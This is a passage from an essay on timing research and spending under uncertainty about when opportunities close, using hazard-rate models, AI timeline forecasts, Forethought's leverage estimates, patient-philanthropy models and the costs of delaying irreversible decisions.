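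This distinction disappears when the hazard is constant. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year, so that the window stays open for ten years on average. An insight for the final decision has a 61% chance of arriving before that decision is made. An insight that is useful every year has the same 61% chance of arriving while the window is open. If it does, the window can be expected to last another ten years, because a constant hazard does not increase with age. This insight therefore also keeps 61% of its value.

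Researchers also rarely know how long a study will take. If the deadline is six years away, a study that is certain to take five years will finish in time, while one that is equally likely to take three years or seven will miss the deadline half the time. If the window instead has a constant hazard of closing of 20% a year, the unpredictable study has a slightly better chance of finishing in time (40% against 37%), because finishing two years early raises that chance by more than finishing two years late lowers it. Reliability is therefore worth some sacrifice when the deadline is fixed, but matters much less when the window could close at any moment.

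### Not knowing the hazard rate

When the hazard rate is uncertain, the correct method is to work out a window's chance of survival at each possible rate and then average those chances. Averaging the rates first undervalues slow research. Suppose a window is equally likely to be fragile, with a hazard of 50% a year, or durable, with a hazard of 5%. Averaging the survival chances gives the window a 43% chance of lasting five years and a 31% chance of lasting ten. Using the average hazard of 27.5% would give 25% and 6%. Nearly all the windows that last ten years are durable, so the average risk per year among surviving windows falls over time.

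The economist Martin Weitzman proved a general version of this for discount rates. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) explains that someone who is unsure which of several constant rates is right should discount the far-distant future at the lowest of them. Sozou found in 1998 that if your uncertainty about the hazard rate follows an exponential distribution with average k, the chance of surviving a lag of L years is 1/(1 + kL). *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) applies this result to machine learning. With an average hazard of 20% a year, a project with a five-year lag keeps 50% of its value, compared with 37% if the rate is certain. With a twenty-year lag, it keeps 20% instead of 2%.

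So not knowing when a window will close is a weaker objection to slow research than it seems, as long as there is a credible chance that the window will last. The calculation becomes worthless if that scenario is included only to justify a favourite project.

The hazard rate in Ord's forecast of transformative AI also varies over time. His figures imply about 3.5% a year for the first three years, 6% or 7% a year between the third year and the twelfth, and an average of less than 2% a year over the rest of the century. If the window closes when transformative AI arrives, a constant rate of 4.5% a year is a fair approximation for projects that take up to about a decade. It is much too pessimistic for projects that take a century, because it implies only a 1% chance that the window will still be open, compared with 10% in Ord's forecast.

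Replacing the whole distribution with one date does more damage. Ord divides Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for the arrival of transformative AI into American presidential terms, with a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A planner who treated the most likely term as certain would assume that research due in January 2029 would be in time and that research due in January 2033 would be too late. Under the full forecast, the earlier research has a 72% chance of being in time and the later research has a 37% chance.

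### Acting now or studying first

People who could act today have a further choice to make, because they may lose the opportunity while they study. MacAskill's donor, whose chance of choosing rightly would rise from 60% to 80% with better evidence, can expect to do 0.6 units of good if she acts now. If she studies first and the window may close without warning, the figure is 0.8 × e^(−hL). Waiting is better only if

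0.8 × e^(−hL) > 0.6, which means hL < ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

She should wait only if the chance that the window closes first is below 25%. That allows a study of up to about 6.4 years at a hazard of 4.5% a year, 1.4 years at 20%, and seven months at 50%.

If her window closes when transformative AI arrives, a five-year study would just be worth doing given Ord's one in five chance. A commenter on Ord's essay put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. If full automation of AI research closed the window, the longest study worth doing would take two and a half years.

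These are the longest studies that would be no worse than acting now, and the best study is usually shorter. Suppose the donor's chance of choosing rightly would rise from 60% to 66% in the first year of study, to 70% in the second, 73% in the third and 75% in the fourth. At a hazard of 4.5% a year, the expected value is 0.60 if she acts at once, peaks at 0.64 after two years, and falls to 0.63 after four. She should stop when another year would raise her chance of being right by a smaller proportion than the hazard rate. Going from 70% to 73% is an increase of 4.3%, so she should stop after two years. At a hazard of 20% she should not study, because the first year raises her chance by only 10%.

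Conservationists face the same problem when developers are clearing habitat that nobody has fully surveyed. In *Delaying conservation actions for improved knowledge*, Grantham, Wilson and colleagues (2009) used a decade of records of proteas, a family of flowering plants, to simulate the effect of surveying for longer before choosing which land to protect. Surveying for more than two years rarely improved the outcome, and planners who delayed for a long time would sometimes have done better with a habitat map they already had. *Timing of Protection of Critical Habitat Matters* uses a model of the northern abalone, a threatened Canadian shellfish, to work out when protection must begin to keep the risk of extinction acceptable, despite uncertainty about which habitat matters most.

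Waiting can also be the better policy in conservation. Researchers at the University of Queensland criticised a "crisis culture" in which agencies spent their funds as soon as they received them. They found that with the right delay, the same funds could protect more species, sometimes sooner, because agencies could use the time for research, investment or training. The results are compatible because the best delay depends on how quickly the habitat is disappearing compared with how quickly the agency's knowledge or resources are growing. Ecologists can measure both, at least roughly, which gives them a large advantage over people studying the long-run future.

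One feature of MacAskill's example that makes a big difference to the answer is what happens if the window starts to close while the donor is still studying. With a known deadline, she loses nothing by waiting, because she can act on her original judgement the day before the deadline. If she would get enough warning to act half the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × S + 0.3 × (1 − S), where S is the chance that the window outlasts the study. This is more than 0.6 if S is above 60%, so at a hazard of 20% she could study for up to 2.6 years, compared with 1.4 years if she got no warning. It is therefore worth watching for signs that the window is closing.

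The other assumption is that a wrong choice does no harm. If it does as much harm as a right one does good, acting now is worth only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while acting after the study is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. She should then wait unless the chance that the window stays open is below one in three, which allows a study of up to 5.5 years at a hazard of 20%. If a wrong choice does one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good, acting now has an expected value of zero, and a study of any length is better. Some strategic choices are like this. For example, a campaign for the wrong international rules could be worse than no campaign if the rules proved hard to change.

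### When early scenarios matter more

Ord's calculation for his book assumes that the book would do equal good whenever AI arrived. If an insight would be most useful in the cases where it comes too late, multiplying its average benefit by its chance of being in time overstates its value. Suppose a piece of work would do three times as much good if transformative AI came within five years as if it came later. The early cases, which have 20% of the probability, would then account for 43% of the value at stake, so a project that missed them would keep 57% of its value instead of 80%. If the work would do five times as much good in the early cases, the project would keep 44%.

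The commenter with the shorter forecast thinks near-term scenarios do matter more. Less will have changed by then, so it is easier to work out what would help. The commenter also considers those scenarios more dangerous, and thinks most efforts do more good where there is more danger. People may also reason better about the near future because it is easier to picture.

Neglectedness is another reason, because an extra contribution is likely to add more when other people will have done less work on a problem by the time it matters. Ord agrees that this increases the value of direct work on AI safety and governance now, and he thinks it sometimes matters more than the chance of being late. If the total work on a problem grows by 20% a year, it will be about five times as large in twelve years as in three. On the common assumption that the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the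 total, the same work would do about five times as much good if AI arrived in three years rather than twelve.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built this into a model when he was at the Future of Humanity Institute. He compared work on AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with work on AI that arrives "later", in the 50 years after that. The relative value of soon-focused work is the product of three ratios: how likely each scenario is, how relevant today's work would be to it, and how little total work it would receive. He asked colleagues for estimates, and their median answers were that the soon scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that it would receive a tenth as much work. These estimates make soon-focused work about 3.3 times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10).

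That model assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model makes the opposite assumption, that the field grows in proportion to the work already done. Making the field 1% larger today then also makes it 1% larger in every later year. The value of extra work on a scenario therefore depends on how likely the scenario is and how much work people have done on it so far, not on when they need a solution. Under this model, the median answers favoured later-focused work by about 50%.

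Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two, and noted that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. With the lowest answers to all three questions in the first model, soon-focused work would be about an eighth as valuable as later-focused work, and with the highest it would be about 150 times as valuable. The firmest result was that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, so a very good opportunity in one can be better than an ordinary one in the other.

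### Forethought's estimates

Neither of Cotton-Barratt's models accounts for how good the future would be if the work succeeded. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, adds this factor. They compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They ask how much good a given effort would do in each scenario, setting aside how likely the scenario is.

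They divide that good into two kinds. Takeover impact comes from making AI less likely to take control from humanity. It equals the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Trajectory impact comes from making a future without a takeover better, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. The value of each kind of work depends on success at the other. Preventing a takeover does less good if a dictator would rule forever, and plans for a just society are no use if AI takes over.

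To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill each gave four probabilities for each scenario and multiplied them. They estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions had been met.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
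| No other catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and combine their values well | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Product as printed | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

One of the products is wrong. Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. The note concludes from the printed figure that the future is worth 1.93 times as much in her 2035 scenario as in her 2045 one, but the right ratio is about 1.75. The order of the scenarios stays the same. (MacAskill's 2045 factors give 0.042, a trivial difference.)

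Taylor and MacAskill disagree by a factor of about four or five on how good the future is likely to be, mainly because MacAskill is much less confident that people with good enough values will hold power. But choosing between scenarios depends only on their relative value, and there the two estimates are closer. Both rate the 2035 scenario highest, at about 1.3 times the value of the 2027 scenario for Taylor and 1.6 times for MacAskill. So if the scenarios were equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do better to prepare for 2027 only if they could cut it there by more than 1.3 points on Taylor's estimate, or 1.6 on MacAskill's.

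The middle date has the lowest risk because the main danger shifts over time from an American coup to a Chinese victory. Taylor thinks that if AI research is automated by 2027, the United States is very likely to gain a decisive advantage over every other country, and that there is then a 22% chance of a coup. By 2045, she puts the chance of a coup after an American victory at only 7%. But she thinks China's chance of gaining the decisive advantage rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2045, and that extreme concentration of power would follow a Chinese victory about half the time. Combining her figures gives a risk of about 24% in 2027, 21% in 2035 and 27% in 2045, close to the ones she uses. If extreme concentration followed a Chinese victory only a quarter of the time, 2045 would be safer than 2027 in this respect, so the ranking depends partly on a contestable judgement about the Chinese government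 two decades from now.

If superintelligence arrived later, governments would also have longer to prepare, progress would probably be slower once AI had automated the research, and more people could be working on these problems, with a better understanding of them. But there would be more time for a war or an engineered pandemic to happen first, and today's safety researchers would probably have less influence over whoever was building the most advanced AI.

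For work to prevent a takeover, Forethought recommends that people who already know the field and can start at once focus on the early scenarios. It suggests that donors focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. For work on trajectory impact, it tentatively favours longer timelines, such as 2045, because a takeover is less likely on those timelines. Forethought gives no numbers for this and could not tell whether later dates would make the future easier or harder to improve.

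Taylor and MacAskill call their note rough and describe several of its numbers as "illegible guesses". They initially expected the future to go better in later scenarios. After the exercise, they said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the earliest scenario first. They consider the note's main contribution to be the idea that leverage depends on how good the future would be, as well as on how much anyone can reduce the risk.

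An invented example shows how much their figures affect a choice between fast and slow research. Suppose a quick project would cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points in the 2027 scenario, 1 point in 2035 and half a point in 2045. A slow project would do nothing in 2027 but cut the risk by 2 points in both later scenarios. The results use Taylor's values, with her 2045 figure corrected, and are in hundredths of the value of the best achievable future. They follow the scale in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of the note, where a future after a takeover has a value of 0.

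| Chance of 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 30% / 40% / 30% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 60% / 25% / 15% | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The slow project scores about a fifth higher than the alternative with the first set of probabilities and far lower with the second. Treating all three futures as equally valuable would hardly change either comparison. In this example, the probability of each scenario and how much the work would reduce the risk in it matter far more than Taylor and MacAskill's adjustment, which would change the choice only if the options were otherwise nearly equal.

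### Working with invented probabilities

Nearly every number in these calculations is a guess, so one approach is to find the probability at which the decision would change and check which side of it the credible forecasts fall on. For MacAskill's donor, the threshold is a 25% chance that the window closes before the study ends. Ord's 20% for a five-year study is just below it and the commenter's 50% is well above, so on these figures Ord and the commenter would have to settle their disagreement about AI before they could agree on what she should do.

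The forecast does not always change the decision. If the study would raise her chance of choosing correctly only from 60% to 65%, she should not wait if there is more than an 8% chance of the window closing first. Both Ord and the commenter would tell her to act now. If she had only a 20% chance of being right and the study would raise it to 80%, she could accept up to a 75% chance of losing the opportunity, and both would tell her to study for five years. A precise forecast is valuable only between these extremes, where different credible estimates lead to different decisions.

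Agreement between forecasts can be misleading if they share the same mistakes. The commenter usually gives probabilities closer to their independent view than to the view they hold after accounting for other experts. They do this to avoid "deference cascades", in which people adopt one another's opinions and mistake the result for confirmation. Their forecast with deference included is a bit wider and has a later median. Shared errors are especially harmful when many funders plan around the same date. For example, if ten foundations all fund research that will be ready in 2032 and the window closes in 2031, all ten projects will be late.

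The lag and the closing date may also be connected. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is fast and a window closes in three years, and otherwise it stays open for twenty. A study that takes five years however fast AI progresses has an even chance of being in time. If fast progress would let researchers use AI to finish in two years, the study would be in time in both cases. How realistic this is depends on what causes the lag, since AI might greatly shorten the analysis without making a legislature meet any sooner.

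Fear of regret can distort decisions in both directions. Ord says there is a one in five chance he will regret publishing a book too late, but he does not see this as a reason to abandon it. The list of common errors in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a page about his interview with Wiblin, includes choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. Cotton-Barratt worried that fear of regret would push people the other way. If there is a 1% chance that AI will come soon, someone who prepares for it will probably look foolish afterwards, and it is hard to ask people to spend twenty years on work that will very likely seem wasted. He therefore expected too little work on early scenarios. In 2026, with many forecasters expecting AI to automate AI research within a few years, many people in the field may instead be embarrassed if it takes decades.

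### Dividing the work

One small project seldom changes how useful the next one is, so a single researcher can often choose the option with the highest expected value. A whole community has to allow for diminishing returns. If each doubling of effort on a problem adds the same amount of good, the best division gives each problem a share in proportion to its probability multiplied by its leverage. For example, if a window has a 30% chance of closing early and a 70% chance of closing late, with equal leverage in both cases, the community should put 30% of its effort into the early case. If work on the early case does twice as much good, that share rises to about 46%.

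Ord applies the same rule to questions that AI may later answer for us. If there is a 50% chance that later work will make today's research on a topic unnecessary, people should do half as much of it as they would on an equally important topic without that prospect. If the chance is 90%, they should still do a tenth as much rather than abandon the topic.

A researcher can reasonably work on a scenario they think unlikely if others are neglecting it. If 46% of a community's effort should ideally go to preparing for an early closing and 70% already does, the next researcher should prepare for a late one. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk are in a similar situation. He strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for AI that comes soon, but he thinks specialists already do a lot of this and may be neglecting projects that take five years or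 more.

Commenters on his essay disagreed. The one with the shorter forecast thought most people should focus on early scenarios, partly because such work usually also helps if AI comes late, while work designed for late scenarios helps less if AI comes early. Another had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their designers intend) if AI arrived soon. Nobody has measured how the field divides its effort, and Ord admits he is unsure.

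Dividing effort doesn't help with every decision, because some actions are good in one scenario and harmful in another. Ord's example is American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They may slow Chinese AI down if transformative AI comes within a few years, but by 2035 they could have sped it up by giving China 13 years of strong incentive to build its own chip industry. The government therefore has to decide which scenario matters more. By 2035 there may also be different leading AI companies and very different public attitudes to AI, so Ord advises people planning for later dates to rely less on the details of today's politics.

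He still thinks many slow projects are worth doing. If someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to pay off, he guesses it would still be their best about half the time after they took AI forecasts into account, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. For example, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he believes this has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done by giving alone. But this example is a success, and people who spent ten years on an organisation that failed are less likely to appear in such an essay.

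His guess is cautious given his own forecast. If the window closes when transformative AI arrives, a five-year project keeps 80% of its value and a ten-year project a little under 60%, so the best option needs to be only about 1.25 to 1.75 times as good as an instant alternative. If it is often several times better, it should remain the better choice more than half the time, unless neglectedness and the greater leverage of early scenarios count heavily against it. On the commenter's estimate of an even chance that the window closes within five years, a five-year project would have to be twice as good as the instant alternative, and a ten-year project four times as good if the hazard stayed about the same.

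A slow project can lower that bar by publishing some of its findings early. At a hazard of 20% a year, a study that reports only after eight years keeps 20% of its value. If a draft after two years could do 40% of the good and the final report did the rest, the study would keep 39%. The draft would have to be sound enough not to mislead its readers, and writing it would take some time from the rest of the study. Even if that delayed the final report by a year, the study would keep 37%.

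## Saving resources and keeping decisions open

Foundations that distrust quick answers and expect careful ones to come too late could save their money for people in the future who will know more. Governments could also postpone irreversible decisions so that slow research can still influence them.

### Saving for later

At a return of 5% a year after inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. The rest of the world would be richer by then too, so MacAskill also compares the savings with the size of the economy. If returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, the savings grow about sevenfold as a share of the economy. Somebody who thinks civilisation may last for billions of years would lose almost nothing by waiting two centuries, and people will probably understand more by then.

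Some donors have acted on this reasoning. Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported that the Patient Philanthropy Fund started with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with a goal of raising $100 million. Philip Trammell, the economist whose model of philanthropic saving MacAskill uses, helped develop the idea. He expected the fund to do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in other people's giving. If it earned 5% a year and spent nothing, its first $1 million would be worth about $17 billion in 2221.

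A forum post, *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that the people a donor wants to help could save the money themselves. If poor families received $10 billion today and invested it at 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. If they would rather spend it sooner, a donor who keeps it invested overrules them. The objection is weaker when the aim is to protect the long-run future, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot choose.

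### Trammell's model

In Trammell's model, the good a funder does at any time depends on how much they spend, how quickly returns diminish (measured by γ, or gamma), and a scale factor for the opportunities of the time. MacAskill calls this scale factor influentialness. If γ is 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. If γ is higher, returns diminish faster, so it is better to spread the money over many years.

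Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, begins with a household living off its savings, which has the same problem as the only funder of a cause. Suppose that investments return r a year, and that benefits count for less at a rate of δ a year the later they come. The household should then always spend its remaining money at the rate

α = r − (r − δ)/γ

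For a funder who cares equally about people at all times, δ is just the yearly risk that the money or the opportunity disappears, so the formula can use the hazard rate of a closing window directly. The table gives the best spending rate when investments return 5%.

| Yearly risk | Slowly diminishing returns (γ = 0.5) | γ = 1 | Quickly diminishing returns (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No best plan | 0.5% | 2.75% |
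| 4.5% | 4% | 4.5% | 4.75% |
| 20% | 35% | 20% | 12.5% |

In the first case there is no best plan because waiting another year always looks better, so the funder would never spend anything. When a window may close soon, the best plan in the model is to spend much faster, though not everything immediately. At a hazard of 20% and with γ at 1, the fund would halve in about four and a half years.

Changes in the scale factor also affect how fast the funder should spend. If opportunities improve by 2% a year because people are learning, the funder should subtract two percentage points from δ and spend more slowly. But nobody knows the right figure. Even *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a forum post in favour of saving, says there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

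Most causes have several funders, who differ in patience. Trammell mentions a survey of donors in the effective altruism movement in which 44% did not discount later benefits at all, while 10% discounted them by 5% a year or more. In the simplest version of his model, an impatient funder pays for everything at first and a patient one pays for everything later. The patient funder waits because it thinks too much of the total is already being spent on the present. The impatient funder can take advantage of this by spending even faster, knowing that the patient funder will pay later.

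If two funders are equally patient but disagree about when a window will close, the one who expects it to stay open should also save while the other spends, because a higher hazard rate has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Funders can save this way only if the law allows it. In 2021 two American senators proposed minimum payouts for donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for future giving. Trammell calculates that when impatient funders control most of a cause's money, such a rule can be almost as bad for a patient funder as losing everything.

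### How savings fail

Governments sometimes confiscate savings. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took land that donors had given them over several centuries. The values of a fund's trustees can also drift, so that they spend the money on something its founder would have opposed.

If these dangers give a fund a 2% chance of failing each year, it has less than a 2% chance of lasting 200 years. The expected sum is still about 300 times the original, because a fund that survived would be 17,000 times as large. But a fund that size would probably run into diminishing returns, so the expected good would rise by much less. With a 5% chance of failing each year, even the expected sum is smaller than the original.

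Lock-in is a different problem because the money can survive with nothing useful left to spend it on. A fund invested in AI companies might grow enormously in the last years before transformative AI, but its trustees might then be unable to buy anything that could change the long-run future. High returns would therefore be a poor reason to save if the technology that produced them also caused the lock-in.

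### A spending model from 2022

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for advanced AI. In the model, a single funder with about $4 billion decides each year how much to spend on safety research, how much on influence over AI development, and how much to invest. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of how much research and influence the funder has accumulated when AGI arrives. The first spending achieves little, further spending achieves a lot, and then the gains tail off.

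The table gives their approximate figures for how much of its capital the funder should spend each year in the 2020s. (Elsewhere they give slightly different figures for some of the hard cases.)

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

If safety is hard and AGI is decades away, it makes sense for a funder to save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is close, the funder has to spend quickly. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year and concluded that they should be spending at least 5%. How much this would have helped is less clear, because for the middle case they report the best schedule as about 15% better than a constant 4% a year in their table of results, but about 30% better in their discussion.

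They published the model on 24 October 2022 and named the FTX Foundation as one of the organisations crucial to funding this work. FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days later. Even the version they called "highly pessimistic" about growth assumed that the money would grow by 5% a year.

The model is now mostly of historical interest. Its earliest median date, 2030, is later than the AI Futures Project's current forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. Cook has since guessed that capital most likely won't be useful by then and that donors should give more aggressively. Forethought's comparison of early and late scenarios is more recent, but it doesn't include a spending rate. If γ is 1, Trammell's formula gives a rate of about 4.5% a year on Ord's forecast for transformative AI, and 32% for someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of the window closing within five years. This range is nearly the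 same as in 2022 because people disagree about AI timelines as much as they did then.

One reason to keep some money back is that there may be a warning shortly before AGI arrives. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, by Cook and Corlouer, calls this a fire alarm. In their model, being able to spend 20% of the money in a final year of warning improved the result by 56%. Surprisingly, expecting a warning also made it better to spend more beforehand. But Cook says that Trammell found a subtle problem with this part of the model, and that the results haven't been recalculated. Spending in the model also peaked after the single most likely date for AGI, which can happen when the funder's resources are growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling.

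### Whether money can buy back lost years

Money saved for a final rush can pay for more researchers, but it can't speed up steps that must be done in sequence. Those steps took three years in the earlier example of an eight-year question, so a foundation that saved all its money and got two years' warning would have the answer at least a year late, even if it hired a thousand people.

If a foundation had already paid one researcher to do the sequential steps, which nobody can hurry, ten people could then do the other five years of work in six months. So a foundation that wants to save should pay for those steps first, which may take only a small part of the budget. They are hard to identify in advance, because some may depend on results from the rest of the work and some may turn out to concern the wrong question.

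Cook and Corlouer's model treats serial research as research that gets more expensive as it accumulates, so a large enough sum could still buy it quickly. They found that the funder should spend faster if research was highly serial, and also if it was easy to divide among many people. The first result surprised them more, and they planned to investigate it.

Relationships and institutions also take years to build. Forethought gives the example of a strong AI safety community in China, which would matter most if AI arrived late but would probably take a long time to develop. Donors who save their money until 2040 may not have built the trust in China that they would need to use it there.

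### Postponing decisions that nobody could reverse

Option value is the value of being able to choose later, with better information. Suppose a plan for settling space has a 60% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 40% chance of doing 1 unit of harm, and nobody could undo it. Its expected value is 0.2 if people adopt it now. If they could wait until they knew which it would do, and reject it if it was harmful, the expected value would be 0.6. Keeping the choice open is worth the difference, 0.4. If people could easily abandon a bad plan after adopting it, they would gain much less by waiting.

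The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the long reflection, which Ord describes in *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a low and stable level. It would then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to decide what sort of future to aim for, while avoiding irreversible steps. The order matters because a long wait is safe only once the yearly risk is very low. Slow research would be very useful on that timetable. But humanity would have to get through the dangerous period first, and decisions made then could settle much of what it was meant to reflect on.

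A sunset clause, a more modest device, makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The embryo-editing commission that finished two years late would have had a second chance to inform the rules if they had expired after ten years. But expiry doesn't guarantee careful reconsideration. The US Congress let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, and in 2006 it made permanent most of the Patriot Act surveillance powers that had been due to expire.

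What happens after a law expires also matters. If a licence to mine asteroids expires, the decision about who should mine them is open again. But if a ban on sending probes to other stars expires, somebody can launch one the next day, and it may be impossible to call back.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle beyond the Solar System, at least for a limited time or unless there is wide approval. People could then use superintelligence to help decide how to govern the stars before anyone claimed them. They also suggest rules for space resources that would take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries might accept such rules fairly easily while the subject still seems remote.

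Waiting a few decades to settle space beyond the Solar System would sacrifice unusually little. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could take 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies within range. People could also keep using the Solar System's resources while they waited.

### What a delay costs

Most delays have larger downsides. Suppose that postponing a decision would raise the chance of choosing well from 60% to 70%, but each year brings a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would make the choice irrelevant. After D years, the chance of a good result is 0.7 × 0.99^D. This is better than the 60% chance without delay only if D is less than about 15.3 years.

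How quickly the improvement comes also matters. If the ten points come at a steady rate over ten years, waiting for all of them gives a 63% chance of a good result. If they take twenty years, the chance falls to 57%, which is worse than the 60% from deciding at once. A shorter wait wouldn't help either, because a gain of half a point a year is too small to make up for the risk.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the right one depends on which dangers count. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses forecasts of pandemics from a tournament with 170 participants. The subject experts' median forecast was a 1.22% chance by 2030, and an 8% chance by 2050, that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, which implies about 0.35% a year between those dates. The forecasts of people with a good record in general forecasting imply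 about 0.06% a year. Civilisation would probably survive most of these pandemics, so a 1% yearly risk of losing the choice altogether would have to come mainly from other dangers. At 0.1% a year, the longest worthwhile delay in the example would be 154 years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts a cost that these figures leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, and aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average, and assumes that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years. If the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p and safety work reduces it at a rate of s a year, the best delay in years is

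(1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1 in 40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1 in 1,400. If the value in the square brackets is 1 or less, there should be no delay.

The table applies this to an initial risk of 50%. For comparison, the last two columns ignore ordinary deaths and count only the chance that another catastrophe ends civilisation during the delay. The rule they use, which Bostrom credits to a 2021 model by Binder, is to launch when the yearly proportional improvement in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly background risk.

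| Share of remaining AI risk that safety work removes each year | Bostrom's model | 1% yearly catastrophe risk | 0.1% yearly catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | 3 months | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 17 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

People alive now have little to gain by waiting for safety work if it is very slow, and don't have to wait long if it is very fast. Someone mainly concerned with the long-run future should usually accept a longer delay, and sometimes a far longer one. This difference creates a political problem for any proposal like the long reflection, which would need the agreement of people who would die during the wait.

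Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Once a system capable of AGI exists, researchers can test it directly and use it in their work, so a few months then may reduce the risk more than years of earlier work. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that starting an intelligence explosion earlier could make its fastest phase slower and easier to manage. Both plans might give safety engineers more useful time, but would leave macrostrategy researchers fewer years before the most important decisions.

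### Whether a delay would hold

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could hold back dangerous technology for long. Clancy quotes him as arguing that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and that military science can be kept secret for perhaps five years. But Clancy points out that a few years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. Von Neumann's argument is a much stronger objection to a period of reflection that has to last for centuries.

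A pause that some people ignore could be worse than no pause, because the work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Suppose a ten-year delay in the earlier example would raise the chance of choosing well to 70% if everyone kept to it. If somebody cheated, that person would decide instead, with only a 40% chance of choosing well. The delay would then be worthwhile only if the chance of cheating were below about 12%.

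One breach might be enough with interstellar probes, since nobody could overtake a probe travelling at almost the speed of light. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of that speed would take about as much energy as the world now uses in eight hours, so the launch would be hard to hide. But a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about a thousandth as much energy, and a large industry in space would make even the faster launch easier to hide.

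Enforcing a delay can also create the kind of power that the delay is supposed to guard against. Bostrom warns that a strong system for policing AI development could push the world towards totalitarianism. If a national pause exempted military work, AI development would move to places with less democratic oversight, which might make a coup easier. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months.

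A temporary ban might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding not to get into the cold water just yet. Even if each generation is consistent, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then others with the same preference will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single country or an international body controlled the timing. In the example of the ten-year delay, if a permanent ban would be worth nothing, even a 6% chance that the ban became permanent would make it better to decide immediately.

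An expiry date makes this less likely, but only if the parties cannot keep extending the ban. Advanced AI could make such a limit harder to arrange later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that countries may be able to program their automated armies to obey a treaty, which could then last indefinitely even if every party came to regret it. Negotiators would have to agree on the expiry date before they handed enforcement to these armies.

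## Leaving questions to later AI systems

Saving money and leaving decisions open does good only if people later know how to spend the money and make the decisions. AI systems may soon be able to do much of the research those people would need. If so, researchers could also postpone some of today's macrostrategy questions and work on the ones that need answers sooner.

### Philosophy with a deadline

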